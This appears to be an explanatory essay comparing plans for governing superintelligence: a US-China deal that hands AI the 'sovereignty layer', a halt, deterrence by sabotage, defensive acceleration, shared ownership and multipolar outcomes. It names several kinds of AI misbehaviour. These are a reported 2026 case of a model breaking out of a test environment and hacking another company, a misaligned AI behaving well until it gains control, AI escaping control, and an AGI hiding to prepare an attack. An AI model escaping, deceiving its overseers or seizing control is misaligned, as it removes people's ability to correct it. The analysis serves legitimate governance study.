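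thezvi answers the objections that America and China would never agree with "Not with that attitude", and tells critics to find an alternative if they are right. That may encourage people to try, but it isn't evidence that either government would sign. The authors themselves give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if it does. Together, these estimates give a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe.

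Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects the regulation to slow China too, because Chinese developers build on American progress. He compares the cooperation he wants to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War. Officials on both sides planned the war together for years, even though the Soviet Union was spying on the Manhattan Project. But their common enemy had already attacked them, whereas the danger from superintelligence is still partly a forecast.

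In the scenario, a series of alarming events changes leaders' minds. Kokotajlo regards the 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, as a real loss of control. In the same year, Amodei wrote an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* was published. The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September. The dialogue is a starting point, but officials can talk for years without declaring any chips. One country letting the other's inspectors into a large data centre would be much better evidence for Plan A.

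Growing alarm might lead the American government to take over the AI companies rather than seek a treaty, as a reader of AI Futures Project's announcement suggested. The reader argued that the government could use the Defense Production Act, that many voters dislike the companies, and that a candidate who promised a takeover would have a simpler message than one who promised a treaty. The reader also doubted that any government that believed in superintelligence would leave it to private companies.

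A government takeover needn't end the deal with China, because inspectors can check a government's chips as well as a company's. But it would remove the competition among companies that Plan A relies on to spread power and expose mistakes. If the deal then collapsed, the United States would already have a single national project ready to race.

### Who rules after the handover?

Around 2040, once people are very certain that their AI systems are aligned, they give those systems what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. The systems have the final say over nuclear weapons and anything else people might use to start a war or break the deal. Human leaders keep the "policy layer" and make day-to-day decisions. If someone attempted a coup and tried to launch the missiles, the AI systems would refuse.

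Plan A says more than most single-project plans about who would decide what. It also has the two governments work out the arrangement while each can still hurt the other, so neither has to rely on a winner's promises. But it leaves the hardest cases to whoever writes the AI's instructions. Suppose a president loses an election, claims that the other side cheated, and orders the army to keep him in office. If the claim is false, an AI that lets the army obey has helped a coup, but an AI that stops the army has in effect decided who won the election.

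Alexander expects each country either to give its AI the country's values or to let companies and individuals choose. The AIs would then bargain to settle conflicts. An AI with the Chinese government's values might stop a general from starting a war, but it might also stop citizens from ending one-party rule. The handover could therefore make a dictatorship as secure as a democracy.

The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people. Everyone else would live under an arrangement in which their own governments had been little more than observers. Plan A also leaves open how government should work within the United States, and *Additional research for Plan A* lists American domestic governance as a subject for further study.

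The handover would also be much harder to undo than the rest of the plan. Before 2040, either country can destroy the new data centres and return to something like its old position. Once AI controls the weapons, people can take them back only if the AI lets them. Officials would have to be right before the handover that the AI was aligned, and a misaligned system would have every reason to behave well until they decided.

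Richard Ngo, who helped to criticise and improve the plan, would like a slower handover, and thezvi says the authors would too. Alexander explains that the intelligence explosion follows the handover so quickly only for the sake of the story. If the AI systems said they needed until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, he would give them that long. After the handover, people would be relying on the AI to tell them when it was safe to go ahead.

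## Could the world be safe with many AGI developers, or with none?

Under Plan A, two governments would still develop superintelligence, but slowly and together. Other proposals would stop everyone from building it, deter each country from trying, or make the world safe enough for many developers to have AGI at the same time.

Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* lists four ways a race for AGI can end. The racers could stop, either by agreement or because someone forces them to; one could win and stop the others; they could wreck one another's ability to race; or several could reach superintelligence at about the same time. Keep The Future Human rejects the second option because rivals with nuclear weapons would probably try to seize or destroy the leader's AI. If several racers finish together, it expects that either AI will escape their control or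 hostile countries will use it to wage war. It is left with the first option, in which the racers stop.

### A halt

Governments could build the means to halt dangerous AI work before they agree to a worldwide moratorium. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions that would let countries halt such work on demand. An official who doubts that AI will ever escape control might still want the Off Switch to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, so it could attract wider support than an immediate ban. Barnett and Scher work at MIRI, as do Yudkowsky and Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for a worldwide ban.

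Barnett and Scher rate four possible futures by how much of each danger they involve:

| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies, lightly regulated | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

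These ratings are judgements by Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt. The ratings seem to apply to a successful halt, since a failed one could be as dangerous as a race. Barnett and Scher also say a halt is hard to implement, delays AI's benefits and is "not a complete strategy".

The United States could begin with a pause at home, since most frontier development happens there, but a lasting halt would have to cover the world. Inspectors would watch chips and data centres, and would need to estimate each country's breakout time, the time it would need to build dangerous AI after deciding to cheat. If a country's breakout time is six months and inspectors visit once a year, it could finish between visits.

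Better algorithms shorten the breakout time because they let developers do the same work with fewer chips. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips when the halt begins, and the number halves every year. After ten years the run needs about 100 chips, which would fit in about a dozen servers, and after 17 years it needs one.

Progress might be much slower during a halt. Barnett and Scher point out that ideas may get harder to find, and that rogue researchers may lack the resources to find them. If the number of chips halved every five years, it would take 50 years to fall from about 100,000 to about 100. Governments could slow progress further by restricting research on algorithms, keeping existing methods secret or paying researchers to work on something else, as they did with former Soviet nuclear scientists. They could also dismantle chip factories. But policing algorithms requires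 governments to watch what researchers study and publish, which intrudes on far more people than inspecting data centres.

A halt that starts late is harder to enforce. If AI that can do AI research already exists, a country could make quick progress with few chips. Governments might then have to delete their best models and go back to weaker ones. Barnett and Scher admit that this would be difficult to verify, and a country could cheat by hiding a single copy.

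In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) object to a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it. They expect countries that can't check on each other to continue in secret. This objection is strong against the voluntary moratorium they describe, but weaker against Barnett and Scher's, which would begin with inspections. Inspections can only detect cheating, though, and if the cheating country has nuclear weapons, other governments still have to decide what they would risk to stop it.

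Barnett and Scher would end the halt once people had "justified confidence" that further development wouldn't cause a catastrophe. They think reaching that point could take decades, and say the field doesn't yet have even a theoretical plan for doing so. In the meantime, people could use narrow AI in biology and medicine, and the list of permitted uses would grow as they understood AI better. An international project might cautiously develop more advanced systems. Researchers could also try to make people wiser and more capable in other ways, such as enhancing human intelligence or copying human minds onto computers.

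Barnett and Scher say that deciding what to do during the moratorium can mostly wait. But somebody has to judge when confidence in resuming development is justified, and governments may disagree for selfish reasons. A country that expected to lead once development resumed might find the evidence convincing years before one that expected to fall behind. Barnett and Scher also warn that central control of computing power could lead to authoritarian rule, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. If a slow international project follows the moratorium, its members will argue over votes and vetoes, as the founders of any other international project would.

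### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that countries can prevent a race to superintelligence without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. A country that builds superintelligence endangers every other country if it loses control of it, and has its rivals at its mercy if it keeps control. Its rivals are better off in both cases if the project fails, so they have a reason to make it fail. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think the leading AI powers are already in it.

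The attacks would start small. Spies would read the developers' messages, and then hackers or bribed insiders would corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performed poorly. If that wasn't enough, the attackers could openly disable a data centre's cooling or power supply. They could then escalate to bombing it, or to threatening targets unrelated to AI.

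Hendrycks and colleagues don't think a project could protect itself. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could attack it before it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972.

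They would also build data centres far from cities and let inspectors check whether a centre was running chatbots or a project aimed at dominance. AI systems might do the inspecting and report only whether a site was complying, which would protect the site's secrets.

Barnett and Scher doubt that rivals could see enough for deterrence to work. A training run on many thousands of chips is easy to notice and disrupt, but if a developer could make an existing model dangerous with a little more training, other countries might get no warning. Deterrence also needs security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to spy on the project and sabotage it. The top-level security that makes a single national project attractive would therefore weaken deterrence.

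Sabotage may get harder each time, because defenders fix the weakness that the attacker used. Suppose a country knows five ways to disrupt a rival's project, and each works once and causes a six-month delay. The country can hold the project back for two and a half years. After that, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they call dangerously unstable. They think deterrence could slow the most advanced systems for a while but is unlikely to stop AI progress permanently. In their view, deterrence is most worth considering when a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage seems close.

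Hendrycks and colleagues like covert sabotage partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, so an attack can pass for bad luck. But this further weakens sabotage as a deterrent, since a government that blames bad luck will just try again. A government may also retaliate after an ordinary failure that it wrongly blames on its rival.

Mistaken attacks become more likely as more countries gain the ability to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues say a project can expect sabotage if any rival believes the project is too dangerous. Suppose five rivals are watching a harmless project, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging it too dangerous. There is then a 67 per cent chance that at least one will want to attack.

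Even if deterrence worked, it would mainly protect governments from each other. Barnett and Scher observe that the United States and China could stop trying to dominate each other and still rush to build superintelligence for the money.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't want the standoff to last for decades. They hope that trade and economic growth will improve relations between the powers, which could then slowly automate AI research under joint supervision and share the benefits. As an example of the caution they want, they cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three in a million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A 10 per cent risk of losing control would be more than 30,000 times as high. So MAIM also leads to a joint project, and the governments would have to agree on who supervises it and how much risk to accept. As long as the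 threat of sabotage still works, it gives each of them some bargaining power in those talks.

### Defensive acceleration

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, which means speeding up the development of protective technologies. If these stayed ahead of harmful ones, hostile or careless developers could have powerful AI without being able to do much harm with it. Nobody would need to stop them from building it, and the world could stay multipolar.

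Defence has to keep up with attack in every field where an attack could be catastrophic. If there are ten such fields, and defence has an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping up in each, it has only a 60 per cent chance of keeping up in all ten. Terrorists would also have advanced AI in this world, and the threat of retaliation would do little to deter someone willing to die.

Biology may be the hardest field to defend. An engineered virus copies itself, while defenders need time to develop a vaccine, manufacture it and give it to billions of people. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 despite its limited expertise. They fear that a similar group could do more harm with step-by-step help from an AI.

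Hendrycks and colleagues think frequently updated software, such as the web browser Chrome, can resist cyberattacks fairly well. Power and water systems are more vulnerable, because they can't easily stop for repairs and some run programs whose makers have gone out of business.

A partial version still makes sense. Better vaccines and safer software are worth having under any of the plans, and a government could combine them with controls on the most dangerous materials. Barnett and Scher give the example of monitoring companies that make DNA to order, which would reduce some biological risks at little cost. They also suggest that AI could carry out wider surveillance and then erase its memory, so that no official could read about people's private lives.

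Each of these additions, however, makes the plan rely more on government. Someone has to run the surveillance, decide what counts as a threat and make sure the AI really forgets. The rules also need to be international, because if one country refuses to monitor its DNA companies, customers in other countries can order from them.

### Shares in AGI

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests letting people all over the world buy shares in the companies that build AGI. Governments would regulate the companies, promise not to seize them and encourage foreign investment, including from the citizens and governments of rival states. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company or several would be better. A government could leave only one by helping it buy its competitors or by denying them chips, and the proposal would then be another single-project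 plan.

He wants to rely on property rights because people have tested them for centuries, whereas nobody has tried an institution designed for AGI. Powerful people in many countries would lose money if a government seized the company, so they would have a reason to resist. A rival state that owned shares would also get part of the profits and some say in the company's decisions, which might make it less desperate to catch up.

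Public shareholders could have a much smaller share of the votes than of the profits. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of share, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Suppose a company issues a million of the one-vote shares to the public and 10,000 of the 1,000-vote shares to its founders and the governments it trusts. This second group would receive about 1 per cent of the profits and have 91 per cent of the votes.

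Bostrom compares the fairness of his plan with that of a nationalised American project using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates that world share ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92. If every American had an equal stake in AGI and nobody else had any, the score would be about 0.96. By this measure, selling shares is slightly less unequal than nationalisation. The comparison assumes that votes follow ownership, which they wouldn't with the share classes in his example. It also doesn't account for who is excluded. A poor American would have a vote in the national project but perhaps nothing under Bostrom's plan, while the reverse would be true for a middle-class Indian.

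The host government would remain the largest danger to foreign shareholders. Like MacAskill, Bostrom would put some data centres abroad and might give other countries kill switches, in case the United States broke its promises. But he also wants the American government to be able to stop the company from releasing dangerous AI, and in a crisis the government could describe seizing the company as a safety measure. He expects regulation to be too slow for an intelligence explosion. If he is right, much would depend on the judgement of a few executives and officials.

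Good intentions at one company may not help much if there are several. *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, a paper in Management Science, models a developer whose funders care about safety more than profit. The paper assumes that safe AGI products are possible, but still concludes that such a developer couldn't minimise the harm from unrestricted products sold by profit-seeking firms, because it could only compete with them after the fact. Bostrom makes a similar point about his own plan, that if one company holds back a harmful product, another may sell it.

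He doesn't expect investment to end the race with China, though it might reduce the urgency. He also isn't strongly convinced of the proposal. It is close to how AI companies already operate, and it may be most useful in practice as an argument against nationalising them.

Bostrom intends the plan for the period between now and full superintelligence. He thinks people may have to rethink government altogether after that, perhaps with superintelligent advisers. Shareholders would enter that later period with wealth and votes, and everyone else would depend on taxes and generosity. Bostrom considers whether a little generosity would be enough. If one investor ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away one, everyone alive could have about ten solar systems. But he admits that this may not comfort people beforehand, or satisfy those who want to have more than others. The investor, or the investor's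 AI, would also get to decide whether to give anything away.

### A lasting balance of power

If nobody stops AI development, several companies and countries might reach AGI within months of each other, improve it at about the same speed, and go on competing and trading indefinitely. Some people expect this because training a new model still takes months, so a developer with a short lead might complete only one or two rounds of improvement before its rivals began theirs.

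Rivals can also combine against the leader. If the leader has 30 per cent of the world's power and seven others have 10 per cent each, it could defeat any one of them, but four together would outweigh it. European states often checked one another's ambitions in this way, and players of strategy games do the same when one of them gets too far ahead.

But a coalition needs time to form. Suppose the leader starts doubling its power every month, while the other seven still double theirs every four months. In less than two months, the leader would be stronger than the other seven combined. A balance of power can therefore survive slow growth, or fast growth that everyone shares, much more easily than one member's sudden acceleration.

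The best argument for a multipolar world is that people could learn from mistakes. With a single superintelligence in charge, they would have to align it correctly the first time. If there were many systems of similar strength, one that turned out badly would be a serious problem but perhaps not a fatal one. The others could contain it, much as a society contains its criminals, and developers could do better with the next model. Developers have improved AI behaviour this way so far, by releasing systems, finding faults and correcting them.

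The argument assumes that defence is roughly as strong as attack and that the systems don't share the same fault. It also creates a difficult choice for people who work on safety, because stronger computer security and better protection against pandemics would help people survive a misaligned AI but would also stop a well-aligned AI from disabling the dangerous projects around it.

Competition could gradually favour AIs that put all their gains into growth over those that share some with people. Suppose two groups of AI systems begin with equal resources. One spends everything on growth and doubles each year, while the other gives a tenth of its gains to people and grows by 90 per cent a year. After 50 years, the first group will be 13 times as large as the second. Governments could prevent this by taxing both groups equally, but only if they were still strong enough to collect the tax.

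No single power would govern a world with many AGI developers. The strongest powers might divide resources in proportion to their strength to avoid fighting over them. That could keep the peace, but it would favour whoever was strong when they made the deal, and people with no powerful AI of their own would have little to bargain with.

### One hostile owner among many

The LessWrong essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that a world of many AGIs would end in disaster even if every one did exactly what its owner wanted. It claims that developers will probably align AGI to follow orders, since this looks easier than giving it good values and suits the people in charge. If AI improves fairly slowly, the first owners may decide that a pivotal act is too dangerous to try. More and more people will then control AGI that can improve itself.

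If many developers have AGI, sooner or later one of them tells an AGI to hide and prepare an attack. The AGI builds factories that can copy themselves, perhaps underground or in space, and uses them to become more intelligent and invent new weapons. Whoever strikes first probably wins. Decent people hesitate to risk mass killing, so the first to strike is likely to be one of the least decent developers.

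The risk of an attack depends heavily on the number of owners. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is about 10 per cent with ten owners and 63 per cent with a hundred. The world has avoided nuclear war for decades, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons.

One commenter objected that this is contradictory, because if the first attacker can defeat everyone and keep them from building AGI again, the first owner could have done the same, so stopping the others can't be so difficult. The author replied that it may be possible but bloody, so responsible owners would put it off and someone crueller would eventually do it. This answers the objection if stopping the others is possible only for someone willing to accept enormous numbers of deaths. If a gentle method works, the first owner has no reason to wait,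 and if even a ruthless one fails, the hostile owner isn't such a threat.

The hidden attacker would also start far behind. Suppose it has 1 per cent of the resources of everyone else combined. If it secretly doubles them every six months while the others double theirs every year, it needs more than six and a half years to catch up. During that time it must conceal its factories, energy use and waste heat from rivals that also have excellent AI. But it may not need to catch up, because an engineered pandemic could kill most people without an army, and an attacker who had prepared a shelter might accept that outcome. The objection is therefore strongest where attack takes far fewer resources than defence, which is also where defensive acceleration would fail.

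*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers several ways out. A few owners with similar values could act together to stop AGI from spreading. A loose coalition could have its AGIs watch everyone, perhaps using encryption to protect privacy. The author thinks the world could survive for a while with a handful of governments controlling superintelligence, but not indefinitely. The author's remaining hope is that the first people with AGI will see the danger, declare a global moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible and share the benefits. The author fears a multipolar world enough to return to a plan in which whoever builds AGI first stops the rest.

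### Losing influence without a coup

People might also lose control in a multipolar world where nobody attacks anyone. Jan Kulveit and colleagues named this danger in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. As AI replaces workers, taxpayers and soldiers, governments and companies can keep running while responding less to what people want.

Competition drives the process. Keep The Future Human describes a chief executive whose competitors use AI to make faster and better decisions. The executive's own AI first carries out orders, then gives consistently good advice. Eventually the executive's job is to click "yes, go ahead". An executive who insisted on understanding every decision would lose business to one who didn't. If a person needs a day to review a decision that an AI makes in a minute, the AI could make 1,440 decisions in that time.

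Hendrycks and colleagues expect armies to delegate to AI in the same way, because a force without AI would lose to one that had it. Each decision to delegate would be sensible, but eventually switching the systems off would mean shutting down the economy or leaving the country undefended, and people would have forgotten how to do the work themselves. This could happen without any AI disobeying an order. Having more developers doesn't prevent it, and may speed it up by increasing competition.

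A defender of a multipolar world can answer that delegating isn't the same as losing control. Patients rely on surgeons, and shareholders rely on managers, without fully understanding their work. If AI systems reliably served their owners, those owners might get more of what they wanted than they do now. But patients can ask another surgeon, and shareholders can see whether the company made money. People who relied on AI for nearly all their information, however, would have trouble finding out that it had stopped serving them. Even AI systems that reliably served their owners would do nothing for people who owned none.

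Hendrycks and colleagues suggest some ways to keep people in charge. The law could require AI agents to act loyally towards the people they work for and to tell those people what they need to know. A person or a human-run company would be legally responsible for each agent. Governments would also refuse, for now, to give property or votes to AI systems, which can copy themselves.

Their most original proposal is to give each citizen a digital key to a share of the country's computing power. Only that citizen could switch the share on or lease it to someone else. Citizens could then withhold this computing power as workers now withhold their labour, which would give them more influence than a cash payment that the government could cancel.

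The keys would work only while citizens kept them and the government respected them. Poor people might lease theirs for years in exchange for cash, and a few large companies could end up with most of the computing power anyway. A government whose army and police were mostly machines might also ignore a strike, or replace the chips with ones that didn't need keys.

Rules of this kind would slow down any country that followed them. If American companies had to have a person review every important decision and Chinese companies didn't, American voters would soon hear that the rule was making their country lose the race. The two governments could agree to apply the same rule, but inspectors would need a way to tell whether a person had reviewed each decision or had only clicked to approve it.
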